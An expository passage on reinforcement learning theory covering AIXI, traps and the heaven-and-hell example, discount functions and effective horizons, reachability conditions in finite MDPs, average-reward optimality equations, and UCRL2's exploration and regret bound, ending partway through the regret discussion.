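# Ergodicity and recoverability assumptions in optimality results for universal reinforcement learning agents

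## Agents, unknown environments and irreversible mistakes

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of its theory deals with environments that have a modest number of states, which the agent can see. A universal reinforcement learning agent should learn to act well in any environment from a very large class, such as all environments that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Work on such agents is almost entirely mathematical, and its central aim is to prove that an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment ends up doing as well as one that knew the environment all along.

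An agent in an unknown environment has to try actions to learn what they do, and some actions have permanent effects. This makes optimality hard to prove, and many of the strongest theorems avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity (roughly, that every state stays within reach) or recoverability (roughly, that high reward stays within reach). Neither is a safe assumption about the real world. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, remarks that the real world is not ergodic and gives the loss of an arm as an example. How much of the theory depends on these assumptions can be stated fairly exactly, but this requires some definitions first.

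### The interaction loop

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history h before step t is the sequence of earlier actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) makes the usual assumptions that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

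A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after each history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept after each history and action. Together they fix the probability of any course of events:

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂ …) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

Every expected value below is an average over histories with these probabilities.

The definition of an environment contains no states. Hutter emphasizes this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), where he refers only to observations and lets the next percept depend on the whole past. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the latest observation can serve as the state. A multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed odds,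 is an MDP with a single state.

Leike notes that any environment can be given states by treating the entire history as the state. But histories only grow longer, so such a state never recurs, even in a harmless environment. A condition about returning to states therefore makes sense for MDPs but isn't useful for environments in general, where the condition has to concern reward.

### Value and discounting

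The agent should collect as much reward as possible, but over an infinite run the sum of rewards usually diverges. One remedy is to maximize the average reward over a lifespan of m steps and then let m grow, but Hutter gives an example in which this fails. An agent receives nothing until it first takes action b, and if it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. With a lifespan of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m. As m goes to infinity, the agent waits forever and earns nothing, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

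Averages can also fail to converge. If the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the running average swings forever between about 1/3 and 2/3.

The standard remedy is a discount function, a sequence of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that are not negative and have a finite sum. Write Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … for the weight that remains at step t. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

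V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ].

This is a weighted average of the rewards still to come. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if the agent is certain to receive reward 1 at every future step with nonzero weight. The optimal value V_opt(ν, h) is the highest value any policy attains in ν from h onwards.

The division by Γₜ matters because the remaining weight shrinks to zero as t grows. Without it, every value would also shrink to zero, and so would the difference between a good policy and a bad one. Every agent's shortfall would then vanish in the long run, so proving that it vanishes would not distinguish good agents from bad ones.

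In this definition, the weight γₖ depends on the time step k itself rather than on the delay from now until k. The relative importance of two future rewards is therefore the same at every step before them, and a plan that was optimal at one step is still optimal at the next if the agent had allowed for what happened in between.

### Bayes mixtures and AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment μ, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. It does not know μ, and the usual assumption is that μ belongs to some countable class M of candidates. The agent gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average of the candidates:

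ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ).

In words, the mixture's probability for a string of percepts, given the actions, is the average of the candidates' probabilities for it, with likelier candidates counting for more. The mixture is itself an environment, and one that the agent can plan in. As percepts arrive, the weights shift by Bayes' rule. After history h the weight of ν is

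w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) stands for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates under these updated weights. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the widest class of environments that the theory can handle, which contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute or at least approximate from below. Its prior weights are proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that, without other knowledge, one should give simple environments more belief.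 No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, but the theory is about what an agent could learn with unlimited computation.

### Heaven and hell

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example of something no agent can learn in time, however much computation it has. The example has two environments and two actions, a and b. In environment A, an agent whose first action is a receives reward 1 at every step forever, and one whose first action is b receives 0 forever. In environment B the rewards are swapped, so b leads to heaven and a to hell. In both environments, actions after the first have no effect on the rewards.

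An agent that knows which environment it is in earns an average reward of 1. If an agent without this knowledge opens with a with probability p, its expected average reward is p in A and 1 − p in B, so it falls short of the informed agent by 1 − p in A and by p in B. These shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Choosing the first action by tossing a fair coin gives a shortfall of 1/2 in both environments, which is the best possible worst case. The discount function does not affect these results, because the rewards never change after the first action and every weighted average of them is therefore the same.

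A Bayes-optimal agent with prior weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B opens with a, because opening with a has a mixture value of 0.6 and opening with b has 0.4. If the true environment is B, the agent receives a reward of 0. Environment A gave that percept probability zero, so the weight of A drops to 0 and that of B rises to 1. After one step the agent knows its environment completely but can do nothing with the knowledge. It could not have learned which action to take without first acting.

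Hell in this example is a trap, a situation that permanently prevents the agent from attaining the best value it could have attained before entering. The example is so damaging for universal agents because the two environments have very short descriptions. Any class that includes all computable environments contains both.

A second example from Hutter's text shows how traps differ from mere difficulty. Suppose there are N actions, one of which always gives reward 1 while the others give 0. An agent that does not know the right action can only try them in some order, and for every order there is an environment in which the right action comes last. The agent then makes N − 1 errors in a row, but it can repeat the right action from then on, so its total loss never exceeds N − 1. With a million actions, the average loss per step after a billion steps is about 0.1 per cent. Hutter himself calls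 such bounds vacuous in practice, because N may be far larger than any realistic lifespan. This is a fair objection to the speed of learning, but even a million errors do not reduce this agent's average reward in the limit, whereas a single wrong action in the heaven-and-hell example forfeits all future reward.

It also matters that the agent's actions affect its environment. In sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next symbol, but its guesses do not influence the sequence. Hutter points out that in this setting a universal policy does approach the performance of the informed one.

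### Three yardsticks

The literature has several ways of saying that an agent learns to act optimally, and the heaven-and-hell example pulls them apart.

Hutter's 2002 paper uses the term self-optimizing, which comes from control theory. A policy is self-optimizing in a class M if, in every environment of M, its expected average reward over the first m steps approaches that of the best informed policy as m grows:

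(1/m) · (best expected total over m steps) − (1/m) · (the policy's expected total over m steps) → 0.

In the example this gap is 1 − p in environment A and p in environment B at every m. It cannot go to zero in both, so no policy, including AIXI's, is self-optimizing in a class that contains A and B. Hutter therefore asks whether the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing in every class that has a self-optimizing policy.

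Regret measures the same loss without dividing by m. In the definition that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use, the regret of policy π in environment μ is

Rₘ(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + rₘ under π′] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ under π].

The regret Rₘ is undiscounted. It is usually required to be sublinear, meaning that Rₘ/m, the average loss per step, goes to zero. For a fixed policy, sublinear regret in every environment of a class is equivalent to being self-optimizing there in the average-reward sense. Both terms remain in use partly because regret also makes sense for a single environment and partly because its growth can be given a rate, such as the square root of m. In heaven and hell, regret is (1 − p)m in A and pm in B, so it grows linearly in at least one of them. Leike calls a class learnable if some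 algorithm has a guarantee of sublinear regret, and concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable.

Asymptotic optimality is a different matter. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in M if, for every μ in M,

V_opt(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h is the history that π itself has produced in μ up to step t. (There are several versions, which differ in the sense in which the random gap has to converge.) Both terms start from the same history. The comparison is with the best that anyone could still do from where the agent now stands, and not with what the agent could have had if it had chosen better at the beginning.

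In the example, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value before the first action is 1 − p in A and p in B. From the second step on, the gap is zero, because the optimal value is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, and the agent attains it in both. Every policy is therefore asymptotically optimal in the class consisting of A and B, including one that takes action a first and so, in environment B, stays in hell forever.

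Hutter saw some merit in judging an agent this way. In the 2003 text he proposes counting the agent's wrong decisions along its own history, so that a wrong opening move in heaven and hell counts as one error rather than the loss of m rewards. He calls this fairer, since an agent should not be blamed too much for a single decision that it had too little information to get right. That seems correct as a judgement of how well the agent uses its information. Leike and colleagues object that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, because once it is in one, all actions are equally bad and hence all optimal. Predicting how much reward the agent will collect requires looking at regret, which in heaven and hell depends entirely on the opening move.

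So a proof that an agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments does not contradict the impossibility of self-optimizing agents there. Getting from asymptotic optimality to low regret requires a reason to think that the best value still attainable stays close to the best value attainable at the start, and the recoverability assumptions provide one.

### The effective horizon

Whether a mistake counts as recoverable depends partly on how far ahead the discount function reaches. The effective horizon measures this. For a small number ε it is the least number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight:

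Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k with Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a paper that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes the effective horizon as the distance ahead that the agent can plan while still taking into account a share 1 − ε of the available return. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, events beyond the horizon can change the agent's value by at most ε.

Three discount functions come up again and again, and they behave very differently. Take ε = 0.01 throughout.

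Geometric discounting sets γₜ = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. Then Γₜ = γᵗ/(1 − γ), and the ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 the condition is 0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.01, or k ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, which gives a horizon of 459 steps. This ratio does not depend on t, so the horizon stays the same throughout the agent's life. Hutter objects that every fixed horizon is too short for some task, since five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

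The discount γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t falls off more slowly. Replacing the sum by an integral gives Γₜ ≈ 2e^(−√t), so that

Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≈ e^(−(√(t + k) − √t)).

Setting this equal to ε gives √(t + k) = √t + ln(1/ε). Squaring both sides and subtracting t leaves

Hₜ(ε) ≈ 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))².

At t = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 this is 2 · 100 · 4.605 + 21.2, or about 942 steps. The formula in Leike and colleagues' paper and in Leike's thesis lacks the factor 2 in front of the square root, and would give about 482. This doesn't affect their results, because their argument uses only the fact that the horizon grows without bound but more slowly than t, which is true with or without the factor.

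For γₜ = 1/t², the remaining weight Γₜ is about 1/t. The ratio Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is then about t/(t + k), which falls to 0.01 when k is about 99t, so the horizon is always about 99 times the time already elapsed. Hutter uses half the remaining weight instead, which makes the horizon equal to the time elapsed. He compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan for more than perhaps the next k years.

| Discount γₜ | Remaining weight Γₜ | Horizon at t = 100 | Horizon at t = 10,000 | Horizon at t = 1,000,000 |
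|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 100 · 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 2e^(−√t) | about 113 | about 942 | about 9,230 |
| 1/t² | about 1/t | about 9,900 | about 990,000 | about 99 million |

Suppose that an agent in an otherwise perfect position makes an error at step t that takes 100 steps to repair. It receives 0 during the repair and 1 ever after. The value it loses is the share of the remaining weight that falls on those 100 steps, which is 1 − Γₜ₊₁₀₀/Γₜ. Under the geometric discount, the loss is about 0.63 at every t. Under e^(−√t)/√t, it is about 0.39 at step 10,000 and about 0.05 at step 1,000,000. Under 1/t², it is about 0.01 at step 10,000 and a hundredth of that at step 1,000,000. A growing horizon thus eventually makes the loss from any repair of fixed length negligible. An agent in hell still loses 1 under all three discounts, because the repair never finishes.

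## Reachability conditions in finite Markov decision processes

In Hutter's example, hell is a trap because no action leads out of it. In an MDP with finitely many states, traps can be found from the transition probabilities by checking which states lead to which. The standard conditions that rule out traps all concern reachability, but some require only that the agent can reach certain states by choosing suitable actions, while others require that it will reach them whatever actions it takes.

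### Markov chains

A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state. When an agent follows such a policy in an MDP, the result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, define the usual terms for these chains.

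A state s′ is accessible from s if the chain has a positive probability of eventually reaching s′ from s. Two states communicate if each is accessible from the other. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there returns with probability 1, and therefore infinitely often. Otherwise the state is transient, and the chain visits it only finitely many times. A recurrent class is a set of communicating states that the chain never leaves once it enters. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class, because it must visit at least one of its states infinitely often. If all the states form one recurrent class, the chain is irreducible.

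The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of its possible return times. A chain that alternates between two states can return to each only after an even number of steps, so both states have period 2. A chain is aperiodic if all its states have period 1. An irreducible chain must be aperiodic for the probability of being in a given state to converge. In the alternating chain, this probability keeps alternating between 0 and 1. But the share of time spent in each state still converges to one half, and the average reward depends only on these shares, so periodicity matters little here.

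### From chains to decision processes

An MDP has one Markov chain for each stationary policy, so a condition on MDPs must specify whether it applies to every policy or to at least one.

Two of the standard conditions must hold under every stationary policy. An MDP is recurrent if every stationary policy produces an irreducible chain, so that the agent keeps visiting every state. It is unichain if every stationary policy produces a chain with a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states, which may differ between policies.

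The other two conditions concern what the agent can do if it chooses its policy well. An MDP is communicating if for every pair of states s and s′ there is a stationary policy under which s′ is accessible from s. The policy may differ between pairs. An MDP is weakly communicating if it has a closed set of states (a set that no action leaves) in which every state is accessible from every other under some stationary policy, and every state outside the set is transient under every policy. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the communicating condition to Bather in 1973 and the weakly communicating condition to Platzman in 1977.

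Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP that is unichain or communicating is also weakly communicating. But unichain and communicating do not imply each other. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) arranges the classes in a single sequence, from ergodic through unichain and weakly communicating to multichain, which does not include the communicating class.

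In the strict sense, an MDP is multichain if at least one stationary policy gives it two or more recurrent classes. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) adopts the loose sense, in which every finite MDP is multichain, so a theorem about multichain MDPs applies to all finite MDPs.

### One small example and its variants

An MDP with two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "move", is communicating, because the agent can always move to the other state. It is not unichain, because {1} and {2} are separate recurrent classes under the policy that stays in both states.

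If each action now has the opposite effect with probability 0.1, every policy has a positive chance of both staying and moving in each state, so every chain is irreducible and aperiodic. The MDP becomes recurrent, and the agent cannot avoid either state.

If we make the actions reliable again but remove "stay" from state 1, the agent can alternate between the states, or go to state 2 and remain there. The second policy makes state 1 transient, so the MDP is no longer recurrent, but it is unichain and communicating. If we also remove "move" from state 2, the agent ends up in state 2 permanently under every policy. The MDP is still unichain but no longer communicating, because state 1 can't be reached from state 2.

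The next example restores the original MDP and adds a start state 0, from which both actions lead to state 1. The agent can never return to state 0, so the MDP is not communicating. It is weakly communicating, because every policy leaves state 0 after one step. The agent therefore loses access to state 0 whatever policy it follows.

The final example omits the start state and gives the agent a third action in state 2, "quit", which leads to an absorbing state 3 that no action leaves. The only closed set of communicating states is now {3}. States 1 and 2 lie outside it, but under a policy that never quits, the agent remains in them forever. They are therefore not transient under every policy, so this MDP is not even weakly communicating.

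An absorbing state does not always have this effect. Suppose that there is no "quit" action, but that in states 1 and 2 the agent breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step and moves to state 3. Every policy then ends in state 3, after 100 steps on average, and the MDP is unichain. However low the reward in state 3, no policy has a better long-run average than any other, because they all end there. So the unichain condition allows an irreversible loss as long as the agent could not have avoided it.

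| Variant | Recurrent | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable "stay" and "move" | no | no | yes | yes |
| Each action fails with probability 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No "stay" in state 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No "stay" in state 1, no "move" in state 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Start state added | no | no | no | yes |
| "Quit" and absorbing state added | no | no | no | no |
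| Unavoidable breakdown into state 3 | no | yes | no | yes |

A computer can quickly test whether an MDP is communicating by following the possible transitions between states. The unichain condition must hold for every policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Testing whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for large MDPs.

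### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The meaning of "ergodic" varies. Dewanto and Gallagher define an ergodic class of states in a chain as one that is recurrent and aperiodic, but they note that the term does not require aperiodicity in ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics. Authors also disagree on whether a whole MDP is ergodic only if the condition holds under every policy or if it holds under at least one.

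*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) follows Kallenberg's (2002) definitions and uses "ergodic" as a synonym for recurrent, meaning that every deterministic stationary policy produces a single recurrent class. Leike and colleagues also describe ergodicity as requiring the agent to return to a starting state regardless of its policy. Hutter (2002) uses a much weaker condition, calling an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. He describes this as the least demanding definition and remarks that other authors often require every policy to be ergodic. Ryabko and Hutter also use the weaker definition in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008).

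The two-state MDP with reliable actions is ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in Kallenberg's, which is stronger. In an MDP that is ergodic in Kallenberg's sense, an agent keeps returning to every state even if it makes no effort to explore, although it may never try some actions. When an MDP is ergodic only in Hutter's sense, a proof that an agent learns has to include a policy that explores, because an agent in the two-state MDP, for example, can stay in state 1 forever and never find out that state 2 gives more reward. Below, "ergodic" alone means ergodic in Hutter's sense.

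### Why Hutter's condition equals communicating

For finite MDPs, Hutter's condition holds exactly when the MDP is communicating.

Suppose first that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and let s and s′ be any two states. The policy visits s and later s′, so some path from s to s′ has positive probability. Removing any loops leaves a path that visits each state at most once, so a stationary policy can take the action used at each state on the path. Under this policy, s′ is accessible from s. Since s and s′ were arbitrary, the MDP is communicating.

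For the converse, suppose that a communicating MDP has N states and A actions, and let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability. Any state can be reached from any other by a path of at most N − 1 steps. An agent that picks its actions uniformly at random takes the right action at each step of this path with probability 1/A, and the right transition follows with probability at least p. Hutter's proof that agents can learn in ergodic MDPs uses the resulting bound: the random agent reaches the target within N − 1 steps with probability at least

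q = (p/A)^(N − 1).

This holds wherever the agent starts, so its probability of missing the target in k successive blocks of N − 1 steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. The agent therefore reaches the target with probability 1. The same argument applies after each visit, so it visits the target infinitely often. Because there are finitely many states, the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and the random policy meets Hutter's condition.

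The argument holds even if the actions are not equally likely, as long as each has a positive probability. This agrees with *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025), where an MDP is communicating if and only if every policy that gives each action a positive probability in each state is recurrent.

The bound gives little information about how quickly the agent reaches a given state. With 10 states, 2 actions and deterministic transitions, q is 1/512, and the expected wait is at most 9 · 512 = 4,608 steps. With 50 states, the bound rises to about 2.8 × 10^16 steps. Regret bounds therefore need a finer measure, the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route.

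The converse also depends on the number of states being finite. A counterexample has states 0, 1, 2, … and a single action. The action leads from 0 to 1, and from any other state it leads one step up with probability 2/3 and one step down with probability 1/3. Every state is accessible from every other, so the MDP is communicating. But because of the upward drift, an agent in state 1 has only probability 1/2 of ever returning to state 0. With probability 1, the agent visits each state only finitely often, and since there is only one policy, no policy can visit them infinitely often.

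### Optimal policies in a known finite MDP

None of these conditions is necessary for an optimal policy to exist. The gain of a stationary policy from state s is its long-run average reward starting in s, and the optimal gain g(s) is the highest that any policy attains. Every finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that attains the optimal gain from every state, even if the MDP has many traps. The standard reference for this result is Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994).

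One proof that some deterministic stationary policy has the highest gain uses discounting and needs no reachability condition. With N states and A actions, there are only A^N deterministic stationary policies, and for each geometric discount factor γ, at least one of them is optimal from every state. The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide or cross only finitely often. Beyond the last crossing, the same policy remains optimal for all γ up to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the existence of such a policy to Blackwell in 1962. As γ approaches 1, the normalized discounted value approaches the gain, so this policy also has the highest gain.

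The two heaven-and-hell environments are finite MDPs of this kind. Each has an optimal stationary policy, which first takes the action that leads to heaven. The two policies differ, and the agent doesn't know which one it needs. An agent that knows its finite MDP can follow an optimal policy from the start, so traps are an obstacle only when the agent has to learn the MDP.

In a communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every state. An agent can act at random until it reaches a state from which the highest gain is achievable, and then follow an optimal policy. It reaches such a state with probability 1, and the rewards it collects before then don't affect its long-run average. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent may first pass through some transient states, but these don't affect the average either.

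Conversely, if the optimal gain is constant for every assignment of rewards, the MDP must be weakly communicating. Every finite MDP contains a closed set C of states that can all reach one another. If the MDP is not weakly communicating, some policy can stay outside C forever from some starting state. Suppose every state outside C gives reward 1 and every state in C gives reward 0. The optimal gain is then 1 from that starting state and 0 from C. For a particular assignment of rewards, however, the optimal gain may be constant even if the MDP is not weakly communicating. This would happen in the example if state 3 gave as much reward as the best of the other states, because quitting would not reduce the long-run average reward.

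### One optimality equation or two

A constant gain also simplifies the equation that determines optimal policies. In a weakly communicating MDP this equation has the form

g + u(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · u(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and p(s′ | s, a) the transition probability. The unknowns are a single number g and a relative value u(s) for each state, which measures how good a position s is apart from the long-run average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) assumes weak communication for this reason, so that it can treat the gain as a single number.

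Let state 1 of the two-state example pay 0.4 per step and state 2 pay 1, whatever the agent does. The equation becomes

g + u(1) = 0.4 + max{u(1), u(2)} and g + u(2) = 1 + max{u(1), u(2)}.

The solution is g = 1 and u(2) − u(1) = 0.6. An agent that starts in state 1 receives 0.4 instead of 1 for one step and then does as well as one that started in state 2, so it loses 0.6 in total. In any communicating MDP, the total reward lost by being in a worse state is likewise finite, so the average loss per step approaches zero as the agent's lifetime grows.

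Now add the "quit" action and let state 3 pay 0. The optimal gain is 1 from states 1 and 2 but 0 from state 3, so the wrong state can cost 1 per step forever. A single equation is no longer enough. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the general pair:

g(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · g(s′),

g(s) + u(s) = max over a in A*(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · u(s′) ],

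where A*(s) contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. That equation removes every action that would lower the best average still attainable, and the second chooses among the rest. In state 2 it removes "quit".

If we drop the first equation and take the maximum in the second over all actions, the system can have impossible solutions. One is g(1) = g(2) = 1.5, g(3) = 0, u(1) = 0, u(2) = 1.1 and u(3) = 1.6, which gives an average of 1.5 in an MDP where no reward exceeds 1. In state 2, "quit" attains the maximum. The equation for state 3 is g(3) + u(3) = 0 + u(3), which leaves u(3) free, so the trap can have any relative value. If the gain is constant, every action satisfies the first equation, so it excludes none and only the second equation is needed.

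Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem, and mention a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. Their method uses Bather's decomposition, which splits any finite MDP into communicating parts and transient states. In the example the parts are {1, 2} and {3}. The algorithm learns the best average reward within each part, then solves a smaller problem in which the agent either stays in its current part or moves to another. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge to the optimal gain with probability 1, and that the algorithm produces optimal policies after finite time.

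This is consistent with the heaven-and-hell example because the algorithm, unlike a lone agent, is given the possible transitions in advance and may use data from a simulator or many separate runs. Yu and Heidt note that a single run may not provide data from all the relevant parts of a multichain MDP.

### When there are infinitely many states

An infinite environment may have no optimal policy, even for an agent that knows everything about it. The lecture notes *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* give an example with levels 1, 2, 3, and so on. At each level i, the agent can climb to the next level or stop permanently. It receives a reward of 0 at each step while climbing, and 1 − 1/i at every step after stopping at level i.

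An agent that stops at level 100 has a long-run average of 0.99, and one that stops at level 1,000 has 0.999. Stopping at a higher level always gives a higher average, which can come as close to 1 as we like. No policy attains 1, because an agent that stops at any level averages less than 1 and one that never stops averages 0. Randomizing doesn't help, because the expected average is then a mixture of numbers below 1.

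Discounting removes the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping at level i has the value 0.99ⁱ · (1 − 1/i), which is highest at levels 10 and 11, at about 0.814 for both. Leike and colleagues rely on a general theorem that every environment in their setting, with finitely many actions and percepts, has an optimal policy for discounted reward. Such a policy exists because rewards beyond the effective horizon hardly affect the value, so an agent gains nothing by postponing its reward indefinitely.

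The average-reward problem also goes away if stopping is reversible. Suppose that the agent at level i can either rest for a step, with reward 1 − 1/i, or climb, with reward 0, and that it can always climb again after a rest. Let it rest for i steps at each level i before it climbs. By the time it leaves level L it has collected L(L − 1)/2 in L(L + 3)/2 steps, an average of

(L − 1)/(L + 3).

This is about 0.69 at level 10, 0.96 at level 100 and 0.996 at level 1,000, and it converges to 1. The agent attains the supremum because it rests longer at each new level, so the share of its time spent climbing goes to zero. Ryabko and Hutter use the same technique in environments with infinitely many slot-machine arms. The policy must depend on how long the agent has rested. Under a deterministic policy that depends only on the level, the agent either rests at some level forever or never rests, and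 so gets less than 1.

In this second version the agent can never go back down, so no two levels communicate, and the environment is neither communicating nor weakly communicating. It is not unichain either, because a policy that always rests at levels 1 and 2 makes each of them a separate recurrent class. The environment still contains no trap, because an average reward of 1 remains attainable from every level the agent can reach. Similarly, an environment whose state is its whole history never returns to an earlier state, but its optimal average reward can remain attainable. An optimal average may also fail to exist in such environments, so Ryabko and Hutter assume in their theorems that one exists.

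## Exploration and regret when every state can be reached

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities of its MDP has to estimate them, and an estimate improves only when the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action again. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.1. After n tries, the observed failure rate typically differs from 0.1 by about 0.3/√n, which is 0.03 after 100 tries and 0.003 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many tries, but the agent in the heaven-and-hell example gets only one.

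When every state can be reached from every other, an agent can always return to a state it has left, but the return may take many steps. Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps.

### A combination lock

Consider a lock with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to position 0, and which action is correct varies by position. After ten correct choices in a row, the lock opens and gives a reward of 1, and the next action returns the agent to position 0. All other rewards are 0. This MDP has 11 states and is communicating.

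The right policy opens the lock in 10 steps. For an agent that chooses at random, let Eₙ be the expected number of steps until it has made n correct choices in a row. It first needs n − 1 correct choices in a row and then takes one more step, which sends it back to the start with probability 1/2. Hence

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + Eₙ/2, which gives Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

The wait under random play is 2,046 steps for ten positions and more than two million for twenty. Each extra position doubles this wait but adds only one step for the right policy.

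An agent that can see its position and knows that the actions are reliable can open the lock much sooner. It remembers its errors, so it makes at most one in each position. The failed attempts take at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps and the successful one takes 10, so the lock opens within 65 steps. The exponential wait comes from exploring without a plan, so an efficient learner has to deliberately visit the places it knows least about.

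### How UCRL2 explores

If actions are unreliable, one try per position is not enough, and the agent has to decide how much more data it needs. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with UCRL2, an algorithm that plans as if its environment were the best one compatible with the data.

UCRL2 works in episodes. At the start of each, it computes the average reward for every state s and action a, and the share of visits that led to each next state. Let N(s, a) be the number of earlier visits, counted as 1 if there were none, and t the current step. The algorithm treats an MDP as plausible if its mean rewards lie within

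√( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2N(s, a)) )

of the observed averages and its transition probabilities differ from the observed shares, summed over all next states, by at most

√( 14S ln(2At/δ) / N(s, a) ).

δ is the probability of failure the user will accept. At step t, the true MDP is outside this confidence set with probability at most δ/(15t⁶). The limits are loose. In the lock, with δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the second limit is √(1,739/N). Two probability distributions differ by at most 2 in total, so this limit excludes nothing until the agent has tried the action about 435 times.

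UCRL2 then finds the plausible MDP with the highest optimal gain and a near-optimal policy for it. To do this, it computes the highest total reward attainable in one step, then in two steps, and so on. At each stage it assigns every action its highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the limits allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It stops when the resulting policy is within 1/√t of the optimum.

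The agent then follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes combined. This rule keeps the number of episodes below SA · log₂(8T/(SA)), or about 406 in a million steps for the lock. Each change of policy can add up to a full journey across the MDP's worth of regret, so it helps that changes are rare.

Optimism leads to exploration because, as long as the true MDP is in the confidence set, the predicted average reward is at least about as high as the true optimum. If the agent earns what the model predicts, it has little regret. If it earns less, some of the model's rewards or transition probabilities must be wrong in places the agent visits, and the data from those places narrow the confidence set.

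### Where travel time enters the proof

In symbols, the diameter of an MDP is

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[number of steps from s to s′ under π].

For the lock D is 10, since opening it from the start takes 10 steps and no other journey takes longer.

Jaksch and colleagues define regret as T times the optimal gain, minus the rewards that the agent collects. In expectation this differs from the definition used so far by at most a term of order D. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T > 1 and every starting state, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

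34 · DS · √( AT ln(T/δ) ).

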